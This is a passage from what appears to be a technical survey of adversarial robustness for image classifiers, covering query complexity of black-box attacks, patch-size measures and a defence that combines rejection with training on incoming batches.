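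Most photographs have no digital signature, and a signature can't show whether someone altered the object before it was photographed. The secrets in inconsistency-based detectors are also much weaker than a cryptographic key. Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet's secret autoencoders by training 32 of their own, but generating 32 other keys wouldn't let an attacker forge a signature.

An attacker may also have to learn about the system by sending it queries. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who knows the task and the training method but not the training data, and ask how many queries this attacker needs to cause at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge could. Their lower bound depends on how much the classifier's boundary varies between training runs. If no fixed plan of attack works against more than one in a million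 of the possible classifiers, the attacker needs about 20 queries, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases.

For a simple two-dimensional task, they proved that the number of queries needed to attack a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They suspect that neural networks can be attacked with far fewer queries, and the success of transferred attacks supports this. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that if a perfect attacker needs few queries, then a robust classifier can be learned from few training examples.

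### Unusual distances and batches of images

The proof uses the triangle inequality to conclude that two changes of size $\epsilon/2$ together make a change of at most $\epsilon$. This inequality holds for all the usual norms but not for every measure of an attack's size. Researchers often measure an adversarial patch, a visible sticker placed on an image, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. If the attacker puts a 25-pixel patch in one corner of a 28 by 28 digit and the classifier's search changes 25 pixels in the opposite corner, a single rectangular patch covering both changes would have to cover all 784 pixels. A detector that withstands any one patch of 50 pixels guarantees nothing about that image, so whether detecting patches is much easier than classifying patched images remains open. The reverse construction also needs a point halfway between the clean and altered images,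 which some distance measures don't provide.

The theorem also assumes that the defender finishes training before the altered images arrive. Palumbo and colleagues drop this assumption by combining rejection with training on the incoming batch. Suppose a clean image is at 0, its altered copy is at 6, and the defender finds a network that gives the correct label to everything from 0 to 4. The defender accepts the altered copy only if the network's label is constant from 4 to 8. Both ranges include 4, so the network must label any accepted copy correctly.

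When classes are equally far apart, this argument covers changes three times as large as those covered by training on the batch without rejection. It also needs far fewer training examples than the known guarantee for rejection alone. But the defender sees only the altered image, not the clean one, so the method searches for a network whose label is stable around every possible intermediate point. Such a network may not exist, in which case the guarantee offers no protection.
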